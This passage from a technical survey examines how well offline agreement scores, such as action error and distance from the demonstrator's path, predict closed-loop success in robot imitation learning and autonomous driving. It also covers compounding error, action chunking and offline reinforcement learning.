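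Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different training method can avoid this. It compares candidates in pairs by the probability each assigns to a whole run, and limits how much any single run can count. It would choose the rare-invoice agent, which assigns the higher probability on 99% of runs. The squared distance is then within a constant factor of the best available, however long the run. But the method is impractical for large models because it has to search over pairs of policies.

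They also proved that any method that adds up separate losses for each step must incur a factor of about T in at least one task. But in the task they used for the proof, the best candidate's squared distance is only 2^−T, which for 100 steps is negligible even when multiplied by 100. It remains open whether every such method has the same difficulty with errors of realistic size. The result for ordinary log loss does not depend on such a tiny distance.

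### Why continuous actions are different

The guarantees so far rely on the policy taking exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time, which almost never happens when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simple learning problem in which the average error falls to 1/n after n examples but the share of exact matches stays at zero. If every inexact match counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. A theory of continuous control therefore has to measure the size of each action error and work out how small deviations affect later states.

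Small deviations might seem harmless in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, like the swing of a marble in a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues proved otherwise. They constructed a family of tasks that are stable when left alone and also stable under the demonstrator's control. Learning from n demonstrations can reduce action error in these tasks to a small value, ε_n. Yet for any method that produces smooth, deterministic policies, there is at least one task in the family on which the loss in closed-loop runs is at least of the order of

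1.05^T × ε_n

up to a limit that depends on how sharply the policy's actions can change with the situation. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps, 132 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. The result covers every training method that uses only recordings from the demonstrator, so a better algorithm won't help if it produces the same kind of policy.

#### Two worlds with the same recordings

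The proof relies on two worlds that produce the same recordings. In each, the situation has a main coordinate and a sideways coordinate. The demonstrator brings the sideways coordinate to exactly zero and keeps it there, so the recordings never show how to correct a sideways deviation.

Left alone, both worlds are stable. In world 1, this is because the main coordinate pulls sideways deviations back. But the demonstrator's response to the main coordinate cancels that pull. The recordings do show this response, so the policy copies it and must then correct sideways deviations itself. The right correction has opposite signs in the two worlds. For one setting of the construction, a deviation changes by these factors at each step:

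| Policy's correction, as a multiple of the deviation | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (the demonstrator's in world 1) | 0 | 2.15 |
| +0.95 (the demonstrator's in world 2) | 2.15 | 0 |
| −0.125 (the best compromise) | 1.075 | 1.075 |

A factor above 1 means the deviation grows, and even the best compromise multiplies it by nearly 1,400 over 100 steps. The initial deviation comes from runs that start in a separate region, where the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated rule that takes it exactly to zero. The policy can learn this rule only approximately, so it lands slightly to one side.

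As Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network on such a system, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation in closed-loop runs rose. Random actions did better than every policy they trained. Random actions don't respond to the deviation, so they don't interfere with the system's natural stability.

#### Escapes

The result applies to smooth policies that react only to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways around it:

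- A policy that keeps track of time can alternate between the two corrections. One of them removes the deviation, whichever world the policy is in. A policy with memory can instead observe the effect of its first correction and work out which world it is in.
- A policy can choose between the two corrections at random, which gives it a 50% chance of removing the deviation at each step. Diffusion policies can represent this kind of choice.
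- A policy can switch abruptly between corrections depending on the size of the deviation.
- The demonstrator can provide more varied recordings. If the recorded situations are spread out enough in every direction, the exponential growth disappears even for simple cloned policies.

For some systems that are unstable when left alone, the loss over a run of T steps grows in proportion to 2^T for every policy trained on the demonstrator's recordings, including policies with memory and randomness. The proof needs systems with many dimensions, 43 for a run of 100 steps.

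These are worst cases. In the walking task used by Foster and colleagues, the actions were also continuous, but the loss did not grow with the horizon. A developer can't tell from action error alone which kind of task they have, because the two worlds in the proof produce identical recordings.

### Action chunking

Most large robot policies already differ from the simple policies in the theorem because they use action chunking, which means they predict several actions at once and carry out some or all of them before looking at the situation again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the policy's deviation over a whole run is at most a constant multiple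 of its error on the demonstrations, however long the run is.

Chunking works here because the policy reacts less often. Suppose each mistaken reaction doubles a deviation, and the system's own stability then shrinks it by 10% at every step until the next reaction. A policy that reacts at every step doubles the deviation each time. With chunks of eight actions, each chunk multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, so the deviation slowly disappears. The policy must carry out the chunk for this to work, because if it predicts eight actions and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step.

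Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's movements during demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how to recover from small deviations. Some runs should remain undisturbed, because the noise also shifts the path that the policy learns. In a simulated running task, this method did about as well as methods that repeatedly collect new data from the expert.

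#### Is compounding error the reason chunking helps?

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that chunking often helps for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The tests used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and tasks from a second benchmark, Robomimic. The table gives success rates for three of these tests.

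| Policy | Libero-90 | Robomimic Square | Robomimic Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 68.9% | 69.0% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 82.4% | 71.8% |
| Average of overlapping chunks | 92.7% | 80.6% | 42.2% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking even though it made as many decisions as the one-action policy, so making fewer decisions can't explain the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues found that people's actions were easier to predict from an older observation than from the current one, with the lowest error at a delay of about ten steps. In one task, the demonstrator paused after reaching a drawer handle and then pulled. The scene barely changed during the pause, so a policy couldn't determine from the current image alone when to start pulling. An older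 image indicated how long ago the arm had arrived.

The delayed policy was less successful on Robomimic. The researchers argue that chunking also helps there by combining predictions made from observations of different ages, much as an ensemble combines several models. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of chunking's advantage, including on the difficult Tool Hang task.

Lazzati and colleagues also proved that a delay can limit compounding error as much as chunking does. Their bound grows as (k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks or delays of k steps, compared with 2^T for a policy that reacts immediately. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 26 billion instead of about 10^30. We can't infer much about a real robot from either number. Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't grow at all because they assume that deviations shrink on their own, while Lazzati and colleagues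 assume only that the system itself doesn't enlarge them.

These experiments also directly test how well action error measures a policy's performance. Across the Robomimic tasks, both the best fixed delay and the average of overlapping chunks had lower error on held-out demonstrations than ordinary chunking, but ordinary chunking succeeded more often. On Tool Hang, its success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the averaged version's. On several Libero tasks, chunking succeeded much more often than the one-action policy, though both predicted the demonstrations about equally well.

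Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the demonstrator instead. They wrote some demonstrator programs that used only the current situation and others that also used memory, and trained policies on each. The policies saw only the last two observations. When the demonstrator used no memory, executing longer chunks of actions generally lowered the success rate, and the best policy took a new observation after every action. Longer chunks helped when the demonstrator used memory. On a furniture assembly task, steps to reduce compounding error directly, including a variant of DAgger, changed the best chunk length much less than changing the demonstrator did.

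If chunks make up for missing memory, giving the policy more memory should make them unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues found that, with a long enough history of observations, policies that looked again after every action performed best. But Lazzati and colleagues report that policies given a full history usually do badly, probably because they need more data. Zeng and colleagues may have had better results because they used at least 200 demonstrations per task and a network designed for long histories.

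Researchers still disagree about Tool Hang. Zhang and colleagues found that longer chunks greatly improved success on it, even though their demonstrator used no memory and the policy had complete information about the situation. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations made compounding error unusually severe. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only its successful runs could make its behavior appear to depend on the past. Compounding error therefore probably explains part of the result when data is scarce, but memory seems to matter more for well-trained policies that copy people.

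### Rounding actions to a fixed set

Developers can also divide continuous actions into a fixed set of values, from which the policy chooses much as a language model chooses the next word. This makes exact matches possible again. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding actions to these values introduces error, which can also grow exponentially. A set of values that fits the demonstrations perfectly can still work poorly in closed-loop runs.

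Suppose a driver always stays in the center of the lane and steers either straight ahead or 10.4° left or right to change lanes. A developer who takes the set of steering angles from the recordings gets three, which reproduce every recorded action exactly. A policy that uses these angles could have a top-1 match of 100%.

On the road, the car drifts 1 cm off center, and the drift grows by 5% at each step. The car should steer back by 1° for every 10 cm of drift, but the nearest available steering angle is 0° until the drift reaches 52 cm, about 80 steps later. The car then steers by 10.4°, twice the 5.2° it needs. If the available angles were whole degrees, they would fit the recordings less well, with an error of 0.4° at every lane change, but the car would start correcting at 5 cm.

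## Paired tests: robots and cars scored on recordings and in action

In theory, a policy with low action error can complete every run or fail every one, so only experiments can show how well agreement predicts success in practice. The most direct experiments score the same policies both offline and in closed loop.

### One robot arm, 82 policies

Cowling did this in October 2026 with a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball lying alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. A person operated the arm remotely to record 225 demonstrations. Cowling held out 25 of them and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or all 200 of the rest.

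The study covered four types of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from networks already trained on other data. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy both on the full recordings and on trimmed ones that began with the demonstrator's first movement, so there were five groups. In total, 82 policies made 930 runs on the robot.

More demonstrations improved results in both tests. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 runs after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100, and its action error on the held-out set also fell. Lower error was associated with higher success in every group, but that would happen even if the error carried no information beyond the amount of training data. Cowling therefore simulated results in which a policy's chance of success depended only on its number of training demonstrations, and calculated how strongly action error would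 then correlate with success.

| Group | Correlation of action error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

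Counting the demonstrations would have predicted success about as well as measuring the error. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. This is weak evidence by itself, because most policies made only ten runs, so chance could hide a modest relationship. But four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

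Comparing different types of policy by their action error was misleading. Across the five groups at 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so groups with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

Two things weaken this result. With only five groups, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The comparison is also biased against ACT, because Cowling scored it over 100 future actions and Diffusion Policy over only 24, and predictions get worse further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both predict 50 actions at once. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its runs and π0.5 in 73%.

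### Policies that never start

Nearly all of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 came from runs in which the arm never left its rest position. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73% of the time. The arm stayed at rest in 96% of runs with Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with Diffusion Policy trained on trimmed recordings. This never happened with ACT or π0.5.

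No demonstration can contain this failure, and a policy that fails this way is even rewarded for matching the pause that opens many recordings. Trimming that pause from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%) in matched comparisons. The held-out scores gave no sign of so large a rise. The trimmed policies' scores looked slightly worse, although Cowling computed the two sets on different frames, so they are not strictly comparable.

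For SmolVLA, action error correlated much more strongly with success in runs where the arm started (−0.81) than with how often the arm started (−0.18). The stronger correlation covers only one type of policy, and some of it probably reflects the number of demonstrations again. Still, it suggests that the offline score does measure how well a policy carries out the recorded movements.

Lighting also affected the results, because the room was dimmer during the robot runs than during the demonstrations. The same Diffusion Policy models, trained on the full recordings, started in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Testing on held-out recordings made in the original lighting cannot reveal that weakness. These results all come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

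Cowling suggests testing for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening frames of each demonstration and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second. No one yet knows whether this test predicts how often the real arm starts moving.

### Choosing a policy during training

Developers also use held-out scores to decide which saved copy of a policy to keep from a training run. But Cowling reports that in the 2021 Robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues, the copy with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best copy.

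For diffusion policies and similar models, one reason is that the loss measures how well the network repairs corrupted actions. Cowling scored 700 model copies saved during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the finished actions stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. Cowling's explanation is that the network increasingly pulls corrupted actions toward those it has memorized, which makes many individual repairs worse on new demonstrations, but the full chain of repairs still ends in an action that fits the situation. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

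Loss on the training demonstrations was also misleading. The policies with the least data succeeded least often but had the lowest training loss, because a policy can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly.

Cowling recommends using held-out action error to decide when to stop training, but tested only the final copies on the robot. Simulated tests by Huang and colleagues support the advice. They compared five copies of one policy saved at different stages of training, and ordinary action error ranked the copies in the same order as their success rates.

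### Scoring the decisive moments

Critical Interval MSE, the method that Huang and colleagues developed to score only the decisive moments, works in four steps:

1. An AI agent marks the critical segments in the video of each held-out demonstration.
2. The policy predicts actions for those segments, and the code processes them as the robot would in a real run, for example by averaging overlapping chunks.
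3. The code allows small differences in timing, so a policy loses little for closing the gripper one step early or late.
4. The final score is the median error over all the marked moments.

On the 49 simulated tasks, the method's score correlated more strongly with success than plain action error did (−0.87 against −0.61), which makes a large difference when a developer has to pick one of the 27 policies. The policy with the lowest plain error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best one. Restricting the score to the critical segments reduced this gap to 25.8 points, and the full method picked the best policy.

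Plain error failed most clearly as a predictor of success for five policies trained on different amounts of data. Policies with higher error generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of +0.90, while the full method had a correlation of −0.70 with success. In Cowling's results, by contrast, more data brought both lower error and higher success. The direction of the relationship can evidently depend on the tasks and on how varied the recorded movements are.

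The method's advantage was less consistent when Huang and colleagues tested the policies under conditions that differed from the training data. They used held-out demonstrations recorded under the same new conditions as the test, but plain error still did as well as the new method when the background and table texture changed.

| What changed after training | Plain action error | Critical Interval MSE |
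|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| Background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| The tasks themselves | −0.36 | −0.69 |

On the new tasks, both methods picked a policy whose success rate was 12 points below the best. Many policies hardly ever succeeded at these tasks, so they were hard to rank by any score.

On a real robot arm, the researchers compared four policies on each of four tasks, in new surroundings and with new objects. For pouring water and moving a computer mouse, their method ranked the policies perfectly in three of four comparisons, while plain error did so in one. A random ranking of four policies has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. The results were much less consistent for folding a towel and unplugging a cable, the two tasks in which different operators gave the training and held-out demonstrations. When the robot unplugged cables in new surroundings,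 both scores had a correlation of +0.40 with performance, when it should have been negative.

The AI agent's marks don't have to be exact, since the correlation stayed about the same when each segment was moved by up to 40% of its length. But better marks wouldn't reveal the failure that Cowling found. Leaving out the opening pause would stop the score from rewarding a policy for staying still, without testing whether that policy ever starts moving.

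### Driving like the human and driving well

Driving researchers have been comparing the two kinds of score for longer. In 2018, one group trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared their steering errors on recordings with how often they reached a destination. Among the more accurate half of the networks, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39 on images from a forward-facing camera. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings also included views from cameras pointing left and right. These views resemble what the car would see after turning off course, so they test how the network reacts to situations a good driver rarely gets into. One network crashed in every trial even though its steering predictions were about as accurate as those of another that usually reached its destination.

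Most newer systems plan a path for the next few seconds instead of choosing a steering angle. Their open-loop score is based on the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took. In 2023, researchers could use nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving, to compare this score with simulated driving on a much larger scale. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. That score usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

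Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested seven planners this way in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop column shows scores from simulations in which other vehicles react to the car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
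| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

Excluding the hybrid, which the researchers designed to do well on both tests, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77, meaning that planners that better predicted the human driver's path generally drove worse.

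IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old and learns nothing from people. It follows the center of a lane and sets its acceleration with a formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is the target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* is the gap the car tries to keep. The exponent δ controls how gradually the car stops accelerating as it nears its target speed. On an empty road, the car speeds up until v reaches v₀, and it brakes when the gap gets too small. When Dauner and colleagues cut the maximum acceleration to a tenth of its usual value, the open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and the closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

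One of their scenarios shows how the scores can diverge. IDM planned a path in a different lane from the human driver's, far from the recorded path, but the car stayed on the road. PDM-Open planned a path along the human's lane and scored well on the recording, but in the simulation small errors in its plans accumulated, as the theory of compounding error predicts, until the car left the road.

The gap can be large even for a single model at a single junction. In *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), a driving model's path always reached the goal when the model planned all of it from one starting situation. When the car had to follow its plans and keep replanning, it covered 76% of the distance going straight across one intersection and 45% turning right at another.

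#### A higher score for the same driving

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that agreement with human driving can improve without any change in how the car drives. nuPlan's open-loop score covers an eight-second planned path, but the simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan before replanning. The hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and uses a neural network to bring the rest closer to the path a human would take. It therefore drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, but its open-loop score is 84 instead of 42.

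When the researchers also let the network adjust the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58. An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

Part of the mismatch therefore comes from scoring predictions that have no effect on the driving. Dauner and colleagues suggest scoring only about two seconds ahead if the aim is to measure how human-like a planner is. But such scoring wouldn't explain why the learned planners drove so badly. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the full nuPlan benchmark, attributes their poor driving to distribution shift. In its experiments, training methods meant to prepare planners for unfamiliar situations didn't close the gap.

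The simulator may favor rule-based planners. The nuPlan paper points out that IDM could have an unfair advantage because the other vehicles also follow IDM when they react to the car. However, when Dauner and colleagues had the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements instead, IDM scored 76 and the best learned planner 73. The simulator also gives every planner perfect information about its surroundings, while a real car must rely on its sensors. PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes, so its high score doesn't mean it can handle everything a human driver can.

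### A planner that cannot see the road

A planner can also get a good open-loop score without any information about the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network called Ego-MLP that receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turning motion, plus a command such as "turn left." They tested it on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, against two planners that use cameras as well as the car's own motion.

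| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Planned paths that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| Going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP was closest to the human path, although it hit the road's edge more often than the planners with cameras. It could get this close because 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows a car driving straight ahead, when continuing the current motion is usually a good prediction. The planners with cameras seem to have learned the same shortcut. When VAD was given blank images instead of its camera images, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its planned paths hardly got worse.

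A similar shortcut appeared in nuPlan. When a version of PDM-Open that received no information about the road was also given the car's recent motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. In a closed-loop run, the recent motion includes the policy's own errors, as with the car that brakes by mistake and then keeps braking.

Li and colleagues didn't test Ego-MLP in closed loop, but others have tested a similar planner, AD-MLP, which receives the car's past positions as well as its current motion. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report its results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, each with a dangerous situation. AD-MLP completed none of them successfully. But its planned paths also matched the benchmark's recordings worst, with an average distance of 3.64 m, compared with at most 1.96 m for the other planners.

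*DriveE2E* (2025) found the same on another set of varied scenes. AD-MLP's planned paths were the farthest from the recorded ones, and it succeeded in only 1% of runs, while UniAD did well on the recordings and succeeded in 47%. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests can be useful if the recordings contain enough difficult situations. The nuScenes result is therefore partly due to easy recordings, and harder ones can expose a planner that ignores the road.

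Even on harder recordings, distance doesn't reliably predict how well planners that use their cameras will drive. Among the 11 planners for which Guo and colleagues report both scores, the rank correlation between distance and driving score is −0.26, and without AD-MLP it is about zero. The demonstrator in these recordings is an expert program, so differences between human driving styles can't explain the weak relationship. Two versions of a planner called TCP have the same distance, 1.70 m, but one completed 15% of the routes successfully and the other 30%.

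Newer systems show an even larger difference. *MAPLE* (2026) lists a planner called HiP-AD with an average distance of 0.69 m from the expert's path and a success rate of 69.1% of routes. UniAD is almost as close to the expert's path, at 0.73 m, but succeeds on only 16.4%. HiP-AD also uses a different method of turning planned paths into steering and braking. This may account for some of its advantage, but a score based only on planned paths can't measure the method's effect.

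### Scoring what a plan would lead to

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different kind of offline score could better predict driving performance. They used published results to compare two offline scores with performance on Bench2Drive. Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between driving score and distance from the expert's path, but the values in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

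The other score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real driving. For each recorded situation, it simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds while all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. It then checks what would happen:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. Because the formula multiplies by both, a plan that leaves the road scores zero. The remaining terms reward keeping enough time to avoid a collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). The car doesn't have to follow the human's path to score well. A plan that passes an obstacle on the other side can score just as well if it is equally safe and makes the same progress.

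Across eight planners, the PDM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. Distance from the expert's path ranks these three in reverse order, while the PDM score ranks them correctly.

| Planner | Distance from the expert's path | PDM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
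| UniAD | 0.73 m | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 88.6 | 73.9 |

With only eight planners, the data are compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5. The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and a planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between repeated tests.

The progress term was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45, but all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, which leaves little difference to measure. The few remaining collisions still matter, mainly for safety. The product of just the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress predicted the ranking as well as the full formula.

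The largest disagreement involved a planner called SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time margin, but came fifth in the driving test. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. That explanation is doubtful because they also say the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which did better in the driving test.

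A more general reason for disagreement is that NAVSIM tests one plan at a time, in a four-second simulation where other vehicles don't react. This captures only some of the consequences of the car's actions. It can't show what happens when the car gradually falls behind traffic, or when another driver brakes because the car has cut in.

### When loss and driving improve together

The strongest case for ordinary agreement scores comes from Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design at many sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models choose each small movement from a fixed set. As the researchers increased training computation, the models' log loss and the distance between predicted and actual paths both fell steadily.

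The researchers then gave each model a short period of extra training to plan a route for the car itself, and tested it in 30-second simulations. At every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The system chose one that was close to the others and made good progress, carried out the first tenth of a second, and started again. The number of failed scenarios fell with training computation C roughly as

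failures = a × C^b + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computation the researchers used. Log loss followed the same kind of curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

They attribute the difference from earlier findings to their controlled comparison. Studies that found a mismatch usually compared planners with different designs, sizes and training methods, any of which could affect driving without changing the offline score. One example they cite is *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), which combined several models for predicting other road users' movements with several planners. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving, which also depended on how consistent the predictions were from one moment to the next and how well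 they suited the planner. In some cases, a model with up to 86% fewer parameters led to equally good or better driving.

The Waymo result is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because of how the researchers defined failure. They counted a scenario as failed if the car collided or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. A planner that drove safely but much faster than the human would fail. The closed-loop score therefore partly measures resemblance to the human, so some of its relationship with log loss follows from the definition. The researchers don't report how many of the failures were collisions.

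The other difficulty is that larger models with more training had both lower loss and fewer failures, so the two would improve together even if loss contained no information beyond the amount of computation. Cowling checked for this with the robot arm. A stronger test would check whether, among models trained with the same amount of computation, those with lower loss drove better. Other evidence that cloned planners drive better with scale has the same limitation. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), planners trained on more recorded scenes had fewer collisions and left the road less often in simulation, with little further improvement after about 20,000 scenes.

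Baniodeh and colleagues also needed closed-loop runs to make their models comparable. Some models drove more assertively than others, so the researchers adjusted how strongly each one favored progress until all of them were ahead of and behind the human driver in similar proportions. They could not have determined these adjustments from log loss alone.

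## Offline reinforcement learning and logged decisions

If recordings also show how well each run turned out, an agent can learn to depart from the demonstrator wherever another choice leads to a better result. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. A successful agent of this kind may have low agreement with the demonstrator by design, so comparing it with cloned agents directly tests how far agreement can diverge from outcomes.

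### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize its total reward, a number that the developer assigns to steps or whole runs. The accountant's run might earn 1 if the right supplier gets the money and 0 otherwise. Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but the offline version has only a fixed set of recordings, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A common approach is to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best choices afterward. The method works backward from the end of each run:

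Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

*Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) shows what this adds with a small map on which two recorded routes cross. Suppose 90 runs go from A through E to B and earn nothing, 10 go from C through E to the goal at D and earn 1, and none goes from A to D.

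A cloned agent that sees only its current location and always takes its most probable action turns toward B at E, because 90 of the 100 recorded runs did so. Offline reinforcement learning gives the turn toward D a value of 1 and the turn toward B a value of 0. The step from A to E also gets a value of 1, because the best action available at E has that value. An agent that follows these values therefore joins the first half of one route to the second half of the other, which researchers call stitching.

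| Agent | Top-1 match | Runs from A that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 95% | 0% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 55% | 100% |

The cloned agent matches 190 of the 200 recorded steps and the other agent only 110, because it disagrees with the majority at E.

Simple repairs to cloning don't solve this problem. If the developer keeps only the successful runs, none of them starts at A, so the agent has no example of what to do there. Another repair estimates how good each action is, assuming the demonstrators' habits continue afterward, and then improves the policy once. Only a tenth of the recorded runs turned toward D at E, so the estimated value of the step to E is 0.1. If a side road from A led to a reward of 0.3, the agent would take it and miss the goal.

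Offline reinforcement learning has a weakness of its own. Taking the maximum over actions favors any action whose value the network has overestimated, and the agent can't try the action to find out. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, counters this with a penalty. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, gives it in this form, averaged over the recordings:

penalty = α × [ln Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

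The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value the network gives to any action, so the penalty is small only when the recorded action has one of the highest values. A large α keeps the agent close to the demonstrator. CQL still favors agreement, but a large enough improvement in reward can outweigh it.

### When the demonstrator is already an expert

Stitching helps when the recordings are mediocre. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that, in the worst case, rewards add little when the recordings come from an expert. With a perfect demonstrator in a version of Rajaraman and colleagues' dead-end task, no method can beat cloning by more than a logarithmic factor, even if it uses rewards.

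Small imperfections change the comparison. Let C* be the largest factor by which any pairing of situation and action is more common in the best policy's runs than in the recordings. It equals 1 if the recordings come from the best policy, and it rises if the demonstrator slips or if the agent starts from different places. For tasks where a run can earn at most 1, Kumar and colleagues derive these limits, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

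loss from cloning ≤ (C* − 1)T/2 + |S|T/N

loss from offline reinforcement learning ≤ √(C*|S|T/N) + C*|S|T/N

T is the horizon, |S| the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded steps. The first term for cloning is the most the demonstrator can lose compared with the best policy, and the copier inherits that loss. With C* = 1.01 and T = 100, this term is 0.5, half the maximum reward, and more recordings don't reduce it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as N grows. But with a perfect demonstrator and plenty of data, cloning has the better bound, because the square root in the bound for offline reinforcement learning shrinks more slowly.

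#### The role of critical steps

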